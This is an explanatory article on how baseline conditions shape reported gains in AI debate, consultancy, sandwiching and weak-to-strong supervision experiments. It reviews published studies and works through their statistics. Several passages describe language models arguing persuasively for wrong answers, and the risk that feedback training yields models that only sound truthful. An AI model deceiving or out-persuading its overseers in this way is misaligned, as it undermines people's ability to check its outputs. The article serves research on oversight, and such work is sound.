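# Baseline conditions in scalable oversight and weak-to-strong experiments

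## What these experiments compare

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into how a weaker supervisor can accurately judge or train a more capable AI system. The related field of weak-to-strong generalisation asks whether a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels and outperform that weaker model. Researchers in both areas report their results as gains, meaning the difference between a score with the method and a score under another condition, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can make the same result look like a large gain, a small one or none.

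### The supervision problem

Companies shape chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This requires raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how far people can do that. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as naming what is in a photograph. They cannot do a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognise one. On the hardest questions, they cannot judge even a finished, explained answer, because it is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to spot unaided. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF produces models that sound truthful, whether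 or not they are.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater could reliably check for safety, or even for whether it does what the user wanted. A milder version of this problem is now common. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who ask a model in plain language to build a whole website, but often lack the knowledge to specify what they need or check the result.

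The problem is hard to study directly because if nobody can recognise a right answer, nobcan score a method for finding one. Experimenters therefore choose questions whose answers they already know and hide those answers, the ground truth, from the supervisor. They also have to create a gap in ability between the supervisor and the strong side. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the strong side information that the supervisor cannot see, so that a difference in knowledge stands in for a difference in reasoning ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also used mathematics and logic questions where the supervisor saw the same information as the strong side, and they used a weaker language model as the supervisor.

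### A judge with help from stronger models

In the first of the two designs, a judge (a person or a weaker model) gives a verdict on a question after receiving help through a fixed procedure, called a protocol. The experimenters then count how often the verdict matches the ground truth.

Debate is the best-known protocol. Two strong models compete to persuade the judge, usually arguing for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues illustrated it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that a non-expert can settle, rather than compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali. The protocol depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to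 lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues explicitly called empirical.

In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, a strong model argues for one answer with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is similar, since a user typically decides whether to accept one model's answer.

In the first debate experiment, the measured gain from debate depends on how many answers the judge can choose from. Irving and colleagues hid images of handwritten digits from a small image classifier, which served as the judge. Two programs that could see the image took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, a gain of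 29.5 points. But the judge chose among all ten digits in the first case and only between the two claimed digits in the second. Irving and colleagues also ran debates in which the judge chose among all ten, and the honest program won 74.4% of the time, which cuts the gain to 15 points. Both figures are correct, but the ten-digit debates also gave the dishonest program more freedom, because it did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. Irving and colleagues regarded that commitment as part of debate.

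In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, generalized the judge's problem. Cotra suggested picking a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, and called this "sandwiching". The less capable group then tries, with the model's help, to reproduce the judgments of the more capable group. For example, people fluent in both English and French first train a model to translate. Then people who know only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, try to get a model to the same standard. The experts' work serves only as the standard for comparison. In the discussion under the post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that the second group's training should use no data from the experts.

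Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set the idea out formally in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, with the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. In their own trial, which had people question an unreliable chat assistant, they replaced the experts with an answer key, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debate experiments. This makes experiments much cheaper. But as Bowman and colleagues acknowledged, researchers can use an answer key to check whether verdicts are right, but not to find out how well an expert would have done with the same model.

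### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, built the second design around an analogy. Future humans will be weak supervisors of strong models, so let a weak model play the human. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. Have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a much larger model on those labels. This is the strong student.
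3. Train the same large model on ground truth instead, for comparison.

Training rewards the student for matching the labels, so it might learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. But a large pretrained model arguably already has most of the relevant knowledge. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether the code follows its instructions, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do, not teach the model how to do it. Burns and colleagues found that students consistently beat their supervisors, though usually by much less than the full gap.

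To express how much less, they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR. The weak supervisor's own score is the floor, and the large model's score after training on ground truth is the ceiling:

PGR = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on ground truth 80%, then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling. It can also fall outside that range, and is negative when the student does worse than its teacher. PGR can change even when the student doesn't, because two of its three inputs are comparison conditions.

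Debate is meant to improve the supervision, so experimenters score the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training leaves the weak supervision unchanged and relies on the student model to outperform it, so experimenters score the student. A 75% score for a debate judge and a 75% score for a student therefore measure different things, even on the same test.

### Floors, controls and ceilings

Comparison conditions serve three purposes. A floor shows what happens without the method, a control removes one part of the method and keeps the rest, and a ceiling shows what was attainable.

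In weak-to-strong work, the floor is by definition the weak supervisor's score. Experiments with a judge allow more choice. The natural floor is the judge answering without help, but "without the method" can also mean with some simpler form of help, and simpler forms differ. In the website study by Zhou and colleagues, the method breaks a vague request into a tree of small multiple-choice questions for the user. They scored it, mostly with simulated users, by the share of a real website's requirements that the resulting document covered. Their advertised improvement of up to 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where coverage rose from 0.359 with free-form conversation to 0.554 with the question tree. Google's coding tool wrote the document with no conversation and reached 0.464, and the improvement over that floor is 19%. The 54% figure is larger because free-form conversation did worse in this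 case than no conversation.

A control removes part of a method to test how much that part contributes, which a floor can't show because it removes the whole method at once. Consultancy is a control for debate because it removes the opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model agrees or disagrees with it, and both then argue over further rounds. Removing the further rounds made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, so where debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

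Experiments also use several kinds of ceiling. If the protocol hides a text from the judge, experimenters can measure how the judge scores after reading it. Sandwiching uses experts, and weak-to-strong work uses training on ground truth. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the strong models' own accuracy beside the judge's. This is not strictly a ceiling, but it is a useful check, because a judge who scores below it would have done better on those questions by accepting the strong model's answers. A real supervisor could not safely do that, since oversight is meant for cases in which the strong model is not trustworthy.

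### One score read four ways

In a hypothetical experiment, judges answer 200 two-choice questions about stories they have not read. Two models that have read the stories debate, and the judges pick the right answer 75% of the time. This result can be compared with four other conditions.

| Compared with | Accuracy there | Debate's difference | Claim the difference supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | +25 points | The verdicts carry some information about the truth |
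| One adviser, wrong half the time | 60% | +15 points | An opponent protects the judge from an unreliable adviser |
| The judge alone | 72% | +3 points | Debate leaves the judge better off than no help |
| The judge with the full story | 90% | −15 points | Debate falls well short of what this judge could do |

The 25-point gain over chance is the least informative comparison. It rules out guessing, but the 72% row suggests that the judges knew or had inferred most of the answers before anyone argued.

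For the 60% row, suppose the judges are right 88% of the time when the adviser defends the true answer and 32% of the time when the adviser defends the false one. The average is 60%, which is 12 points below what the same judges score alone, so this adviser does net harm. Debate beats the adviser by 15 points, but 12 of those points only return the judges to their unaided accuracy. The comparison is a fair way to measure the value of adding an opponent. But if the adviser condition is treated as a floor, debate gets credit for undoing harm that only that condition caused.

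That leaves a gain of 3 points over doing nothing, and even that is doubtful with 200 questions. If different judges take part in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points. The experimenters would need roughly 1,700 questions per condition for a 3-point difference to reach the conventional 95% threshold, whereas a 15-point difference easily reaches it with 200. So the comparison that makes the protocol look better is also more likely to be statistically significant, and a reader who looks only for significance will tend to find the weaker claim.

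The other differences can be measured against the 90% row. By the PGR formula, debate recovers 3 of the 18 points between the judge alone and the judge with the story, or 0.17. The figure rises to 0.5 if the floor is the adviser's 60%, and to 0.63 if the floor is chance.

An improvement can look smaller when judges' accuracy is compared with chance than when it is compared with their accuracy beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and deliberately included many who started with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate, 57.6% chose the correct statement of two, which is 7.6 points above chance but 16 points above the 41.3% who had chosen it beforehand. Among people who heard from a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3%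 to 48.8%. Comparing these two changes probably overstates the advantage of debate, because the adviser group started ten points higher and had fewer errors to correct. The final scores differ by about nine points.

Sometimes debate beats both the judge alone and the single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a real experiment close to the invented one. Human judges who could not see the story scored 60% alone, 78% with a single adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with debate. Readers with the full text had scored 89% in an earlier study, although Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better still on the clearer questions they had selected. Kenton and colleagues found a pattern nearer to the invented one when they included tasks without a hidden text. Debate beat the assigned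 adviser on every type of task, but it had little or no advantage over the judge alone where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Kenton and colleagues described the adviser as probably a weak baseline, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

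## The judge alone, and the judge with full information

Experimenters measure the judge-alone baseline by removing the strong model and keeping the judge, question and answer options the same. In their digit experiment, however, Irving and colleagues also changed the number of options.

Khan and colleagues call the judge-alone condition the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it direct question-answering. It also checks for prior knowledge. A model trained on the test questions may answer them correctly without any text or argument, in which case a high score after a debate is not evidence that debate helped.

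### Solving a question and grading an answer

"The judge alone" can mean that the judge answers the question itself or that it grades an answer someone else proposes. Papers often merge these two tasks.

Suppose a judge model solves 40 of 100 maths problems, and a stronger model solves 80. The judge then reads the stronger model's answers, with no debate or critique, and marks each one right or wrong. It approves 72 of the 80 right answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so 80 of its 100 verdicts are correct. When a critic comments on each answer, the judge gets 85 verdicts right. The critic therefore adds 5 points. Using the judge's solving score as the baseline would give a gain of 45 points, but that compares the number of problems the judge solved with the number of verdicts it got right.

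Grading accuracy also depends on how often the proposer is right. In this example, a judge who approved everything unread would score 80, the same as the judge who tried to grade the answers. Grading is usually the more relevant baseline for training, because the training signal is the judge's verdicts on a model's outputs. The solving score is useful for finding out whether the judge needed the stronger model at all.

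A judge given two answer options can either work out the answer and look for a match or inspect each option for mistakes, so answering and grading are harder to tell apart. Kenton and colleagues use one label for the unaided judge across tasks that differ a good deal in this respect. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the judge mostly has to know or work out the answer. In their version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the options are two short computer programs, one of which produces the right result. In PrOntoQA, a logic test, the options are two chains of reasoning, one of them corrupted by swapping "is" and "is not". On GSM8K and PrOntoQA, the unaided judge is therefore grading worked solutions.

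### Giving the judge the hidden material

The full-information reference is the score when the judge reads the text that the protocol hides and sees no debate. Khan and colleagues call this condition the expert judge, where "expert" means only that the judge has read the story.

The full-information reference exists only where the protocol hides something from the judge. If the judge and debaters see the same maths problem, the judge alone already has full information, so the two conditions are identical and the formula for performance gap recovered has a denominator of zero. The judge and debaters differ in ability on such a task, and experimenters cannot give a weak judge a stronger model's reasoning ability to see how it would then score.

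Even when the text is hidden from the judge during the debate, the accuracy of a judge with the full text is not a strict upper limit. A weak model may read a long story badly, and a debater who points it to the right paragraph could in principle help it score higher than it would by reading alone. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a real possibility, since they list matching or beating the judge with the text among the results that would have been strong evidence for debate.

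### Early studies with a searchable text

The earliest tests on long texts gave judges partial access to the text, which falls between the two conditions. These tests used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages, most of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three short snippets from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could search the story during that time. Some had only the story, some also had the snippets,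 and some had the story, the snippets and the arguments.

On about half of the questions (those whose wrong option passed both of the team's tests for a good distractor), the judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and snippets, and 71.7% with the story, snippets and arguments. Adding both snippets and arguments therefore raised accuracy by 3.7 points over the story alone, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower with the arguments than with just the story and snippets. The conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. If Parrish and colleagues had used only the story-alone baseline, they could have published a small positive result for debate. Because they also used the snippets as a control, they concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

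One possible reason was that the two arguments never engaged with each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid writers to add a counter-argument to each side. They also raised the time limit to five minutes per judgment and kept only the better-performing half of the judges from a pilot. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and snippets, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments.

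Judges in this study could abstain. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges who were less than 75% sure could expect to earn more by abstaining, the share of wrong answers was 13.3% with the arguments and 13.7% without. No difference between the conditions with and without arguments was statistically significant.

These null results apply to judges who could consult the story. With a few minutes to do so, they were right about three times in four without a debate, so a debate had to raise that accuracy to show a benefit.

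### Hiding the whole story

Later experiments withheld the text completely and chose questions for which having it would matter. Michael and colleagues drew on a hard subset of QuALITY, whose questions most readers got wrong with only 45 seconds of access to the story and every reader got right with unlimited time. They also required that the answer depend on more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation would rarely be enough to settle the question. Khan and colleagues applied similar filters, and both groups paired the right answer with the wrong option that readers had rated the best distractor.

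This selection makes sense for studying a judge who lacks something important, but it also widens the gap between floor and ceiling. Questions that mislead a hasty reader tend to lower the score of a judge without the text, and questions that every careful reader answers correctly raise the score of a judge with it. A gain measured on such questions should therefore be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

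In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated a question about a story over three rounds. For each turn, the model drafted sixteen arguments, and a second model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge model was as capable as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not see the story either.

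| Judge | Alone | After a debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 88% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Guessing would also produce a score of 48%, so the model had evidently not memorised the answers. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between 48% and the score with the story.

The human figures need more care because neither comparison score comes from the questions used in the debates. People remember stories, so Khan and colleagues could not show a judge the same question with and without a debate. They used 47 questions for the debates and a separate batch of 24 to measure the unaided score. The different questions probably matter little, because accuracy when people read debates without taking part varied only between 86% and 92% across all the batches, and a gain of 28 points is far larger than that.

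The borrowed ceiling of 89% is a bigger problem. If it is right, debate recovered 97% of the gap between the judge alone and the judge with full information. If readers would score close to 100% on the clearer questions that Khan and colleagues selected, debate recovered about 70%.

With a model as judge, Khan and colleagues also compared debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotations. This agrees with the snippet results of Parrish and colleagues. Much of the gain over a judge who has seen nothing may come from showing the judge selected pieces of the text, and the arguments around them may even reduce that gain. Debate could still improve the selection, since each debater has a reason to find passages that hurt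 the other's case.

Khan and colleagues found almost no benefit from debate outside reading comprehension. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and on nine of them it did worse than when it answered the questions directly. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also did no better with GPT-4's debates than without them on benchmarks such as MMLU. The researchers also noticed that models assigned a false answer on such benchmarks often conceded, which ought to have made judging easier.

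Khan and colleagues suggested that a judge who can see the whole problem may rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate. They recommended comparing debate with a single adviser when the debaters have information hidden from the judge, and with the judge's best unaided performance when they don't. The second baseline is more demanding, and it applies to the kind of task on which debate had failed.

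### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the comparison on a much larger scale. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced every question to two options. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, again over three rounds. From weakest to strongest, the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (roughly equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge:

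- QuALITY, with the same kind of stories and questions as before.
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Models probably know many of the facts already, so hiding the article takes less away from them.
- A version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the right answer.

Five tasks had no information hidden from the judge: MMLU, the maths and logic tasks described above, TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions) and GPQA in its ordinary form. The ninth task, MMMU, combined text with images that both the judge and the debaters could see. Using GPQA twice was a good choice because it allows a comparison of hidden and visible information on the same material.

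| Judge | Debate against the judge alone, text hidden | Debate against the judge alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the text itself, though debate beat the unaided judge in three cases out of four. Kenton and colleagues concluded that even a weak model uses information better when it reads it directly than when it gets it through a debate. This would be a reason to skip the debate if the supervisor could read the material, but it matters less for material that no supervisor could get through.

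The right-hand column matters more for scalable oversight. Kenton and colleagues argue that very capable systems will eventually differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as access to documents, and hidden-text tasks imitate only the last of these. They consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters, so it couldn't show whether debate helps a weaker judge. If we count only the two most informative judges, the evidence for debate on the five visible text tasks is a GPT-3.5 result that just passes the usual 0.05 threshold and a Gemini Pro 1.0 result that doesn't. Correcting for having tested two judges would lower the threshold to 0.025, and the GPT-3.5 result would fail too.

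That is weak evidence for a gain, but it isn't strong evidence against one, because a true advantage of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Each judge answered 640 questions, 128 on each of five tasks. At accuracies around 70%, a difference needs to be about five points to stand out reliably if the two sets of verdicts are independent, and somewhat less here because the questions were the same. On the image task, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could serve as judge, the difference was again not significant (p = 0.11).

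Kenton and colleagues suggest that their mixed results may reflect how the judge models were trained. Developers fine-tune models largely to answer questions directly, and they choose between training methods using benchmarks in that format, so models are better prepared to answer alone than to judge a debate. If this is right, the comparison understates what debate could achieve with a judge trained for the job.

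Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 from the logic task, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Khan and colleagues read all of the human judges' mistakes in their own study and found a different pattern in debates about a text the judges could not see. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. So in the logic debates, the judge often received the useful information but failed to use it, and training might fix that kind of failure.

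Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 569 transcripts of debates between people, and it became a better judge of hidden-text debates. But neither team ran a fair test of the reply, which would compare a judge trained on debates with an equally well-trained judge answering directly, on tasks where nothing is hidden. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges up to six worked examples in the prompt, which is much lighter preparation than fine-tuning, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

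### Asking the judge beforehand

Experimenters can ask each judge for an answer before the debate begins instead of running a separate judge-alone condition. Carro and colleagues did this with people recruited online. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft do or do not exist. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a three-round exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, they answered the specific question again.

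The method uses each person as their own baseline, so differences in knowledge between people matter less. It also shows changes in both directions, which a comparison of two averages does not. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report. The adviser in the right-hand column argued for an answer that the experimenters had assigned.

| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
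|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was significant (p = 0.028, after correction for multiple tests), and the small decline with the adviser was not. This doesn't establish that the difference between the two was significant, which depends on whether one compares the final scores or the changes. The final scores are about 9 points apart, which is only 1.2 standard errors. The changes (up 16.3 points and down 2.5) are about 19 points apart, or 2.1 standard errors.

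The two figures differ because the debate group started ten points lower, a gap that can easily arise by chance between groups of this size. Because of that lower start, the 19-point figure probably overstates the benefit of debate. The 9-point figure probably understates it, because it doesn't adjust for the lower start.

Comparing how individuals changed their answers is fairer. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong (35%) and misled 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%). The adviser corrected 16 of 39 (41%) and misled 18 of 41 (44%). At these rates, debate would finish 14 points ahead if both groups had started at 51% correct, as the adviser group did, and 10 points ahead if both had started at 41%. The true lead is therefore more likely to be in the low teens than near 19 points, though the margin of error is wide.

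These rates also show that debate was no better than the adviser at correcting mistakes. Its advantage came from misleading fewer people. An experiment that recorded only a final score for each group could not have shown this.

Asking people for an answer before they read can affect their final answer. They may defend their first answer, read more attentively, or change their minds simply because they are asked twice. Carro and colleagues had no group that answered twice with nothing in between, so their experiment can't separate the effect of being asked twice from the effect of reading. However, the adviser group also answered twice and did not improve, so being asked twice probably doesn't explain all of debate's gain.

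With language models as judges, the same procedure gave mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large, which would also fit the results of Kenton and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 would then be too close to the debater and Gemma too far away. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it improved even though it is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and began at almost the same accuracy. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they did not vary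 the gap while keeping other things equal.

Another difficulty was that most model judges could already answer the questions correctly. To make room for improvement, the experimenters instructed judges to adopt a general belief about each topic, true in half the cases and false in the other half. Under this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.3% before the debates and 60.1% afterwards, a highly significant gain. Without the instruction, it had scored 91.8% before reading anything. The gain shows that debate can partly undo a false belief planted by the experimenters, but the judge remained about 32 points below its unaided score.

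## An adviser told which answer to defend

When debate beats the judge alone, the gain may come from two debaters arguing against each other, or just from a stronger model explaining the material. Assigned consultancy is meant to separate these two possible causes by keeping the strong model and removing its opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as the control for their debate experiment, and later teams have mostly copied it.

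### The coin toss and the average

The judge sees a question with two possible answers. A coin toss decides which one the consultant must defend, so the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is correct. The consultant argues, the judge asks questions, and after a few rounds the judge picks an answer. Khan and colleagues advise against telling a model that its answer is wrong, because current models then tend to give up the argument.

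Two debaters can also show a judge more material than one consultant can. Michael and colleagues therefore gave the consultant 1,500 characters a turn and each debater 750, and Khan and colleagues also doubled the consultant's word limit.

The score is an average of two accuracies:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

With their model judges, Khan et al. and Kenton et al. ran every question twice, with the adviser defending the correct answer once and the incorrect answer once, so the split is exactly even. Experiments that assign the answer by coin toss in each session end up with a slightly uneven split.

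A judge facing a right consultant is correct when convinced, and a judge facing a wrong consultant is correct when not convinced. The formula can therefore be rewritten in terms of persuasion:

accuracy = 50% + ½ × (how often a right consultant convinces the judge − how often a wrong one does)

If consultants convince the judge 90% of the time when defending the right answer and 50% of the time when defending the wrong one, accuracy is 50 + ½ × (90 − 50) = 70%. If the consultant is so persuasive that it always wins, both rates are 100% and accuracy is 50%, even for a judge who knows enough to score 95% alone.

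Debate has no such built-in limit, because two debaters on opposite sides can't both convince the judge. So debate's lead over assigned consultancy can grow from one generation of models to the next even if debate gets no better, because the newer consultants are more persuasive.

### Human consultants and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues used the hard reading-comprehension questions described earlier, with judges who could not see the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges, debaters and consultants. In half of the conditions, GPT-4 replaced the debaters and consultants, but the judges were always human.

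| Who argued | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) | +10 |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) | −2 |

The ten-point difference between the human conditions was significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues put the upper bound at about 92.5% rather than 100%, because debaters who had read the stories thought the official answer was arguable about 10% of the time and wrong about 3% of the time.

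The experiment had no separate judge-alone condition, but judges stated their probabilities before anyone argued. In 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%, so without help judges would have done little better than guessing. An assigned consultant therefore raised their accuracy from roughly 50% to 74%, and debate added another ten points. This is a better result for debate than the same ten points would be if the consultant had made judges less accurate than they were without help.

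The result is not very secure, though. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, so the mix of participants differed between conditions. When they adjusted for which judge made each decision, the difference remained only just significant (p = 0.0487).

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. This was partly because GPT-4 was worse than people at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy a tougher control. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). They had learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story or for its view of the other answer, and its replies often revealed that its assigned answer was wrong. When it defended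 the right answer, it made no such slips, so judges remained somewhat unsure.

Michael and colleagues take the table as evidence that debate improves with more skilled participants while consultancy gets worse. Debate scored six points higher with people than with GPT-4, and consultancy scored six points lower. But the combined swing of 12 points has a standard error of about eight, so these figures are only weak evidence of a trend.

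Their analysis of the judges' mistakes gives a more convincing reason to expect one. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues report 74% for their experiment, where the consultants were models. They point out that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none has no good way to tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. In a debate, the opposing debater would quote any such evidence.

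Consultancy also looks worse than debate on a measure that accounts for confidence. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who said 50/50 immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average, even though judges in consultancies were right 74% of the time.

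### When consultants become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness directly. They varied how many drafts of each argument a model wrote for the selection step described earlier, and had some models revise their drafts in response to criticism. Neither technique uses the correct answers, so drafts are selected only for persuasiveness.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Extra drafts helped debaters more when they had the right answer, but helped consultants more when they had the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for the truth, so selecting among drafts mostly improves their defence of falsehoods. Also, if a consultant defending the right answer already convinces the judge nearly every time, almost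 all further gains in persuasiveness have to come from defending the wrong one.

In their main comparison, this judge scored 76% with debate and 54% with assigned consultancy. Much of that gap probably reflects how trusting the judge was. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the judge believed the consultant around 90% of the time, which he considered far too exploitable. In 100 consultancies, 50 of them honest, a judge who agrees 90 times must agree with at least 40 wrong consultants. That judge is right at most 60 times, so the consultancy score could not have been much above 60%.

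According to Michael, a follow-up study trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate was still the only protocol in which stronger models led to significantly higher accuracy.

One of Khan and colleagues' graphs slightly overstates the evidence for the decline. When they fitted a line to consultants' win rates and judges' accuracy, they added a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy. That point is true by definition, but nobody measured it, and it pulls the line downwards. The measured accuracies also fall as the number of drafts increases.

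The other half of the finding, that debate works better when debaters are more persuasive, may not extend far beyond questions about stories the judge can't read. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly overall, with no clear trend on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

Models have become much more persuasive since these experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position, then discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person. The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and by 5.6 points more than people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament. A consultant built on a current model is therefore likely to be a weaker control than GPT-4 was in 2023, although policy opinions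 differ from factual questions with verified quotations, and a judge who expects to be lied to half the time is presumably more careful.

### Where a ten-point difference came from

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recorded judges' answers before and after the discussion, so readers can see how much each condition contributed to the final gap. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources, which the judges could not read.

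Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Each method had 448 sessions, so debate's final lead of ten points amounts to 45 more correct verdicts. Of these, 31 came from debate's improvement, 6 from consultancy's decline, and 8 from the debate group's lead before any model had argued. The table gives the same breakdown in percentage points, calculated from the session counts.

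| | All judges | Mainstream beliefs | Sceptical beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise with debate | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Fall with consultancy | 1.3 | 7.5 | −5.0 (a rise) |
| Debate's head start | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Final difference | 10.0 | 15.2 | 4.7 |

About 70% of the overall difference is a real improvement among people who read debates. This result favors debate and doesn't depend on the consultancy condition.

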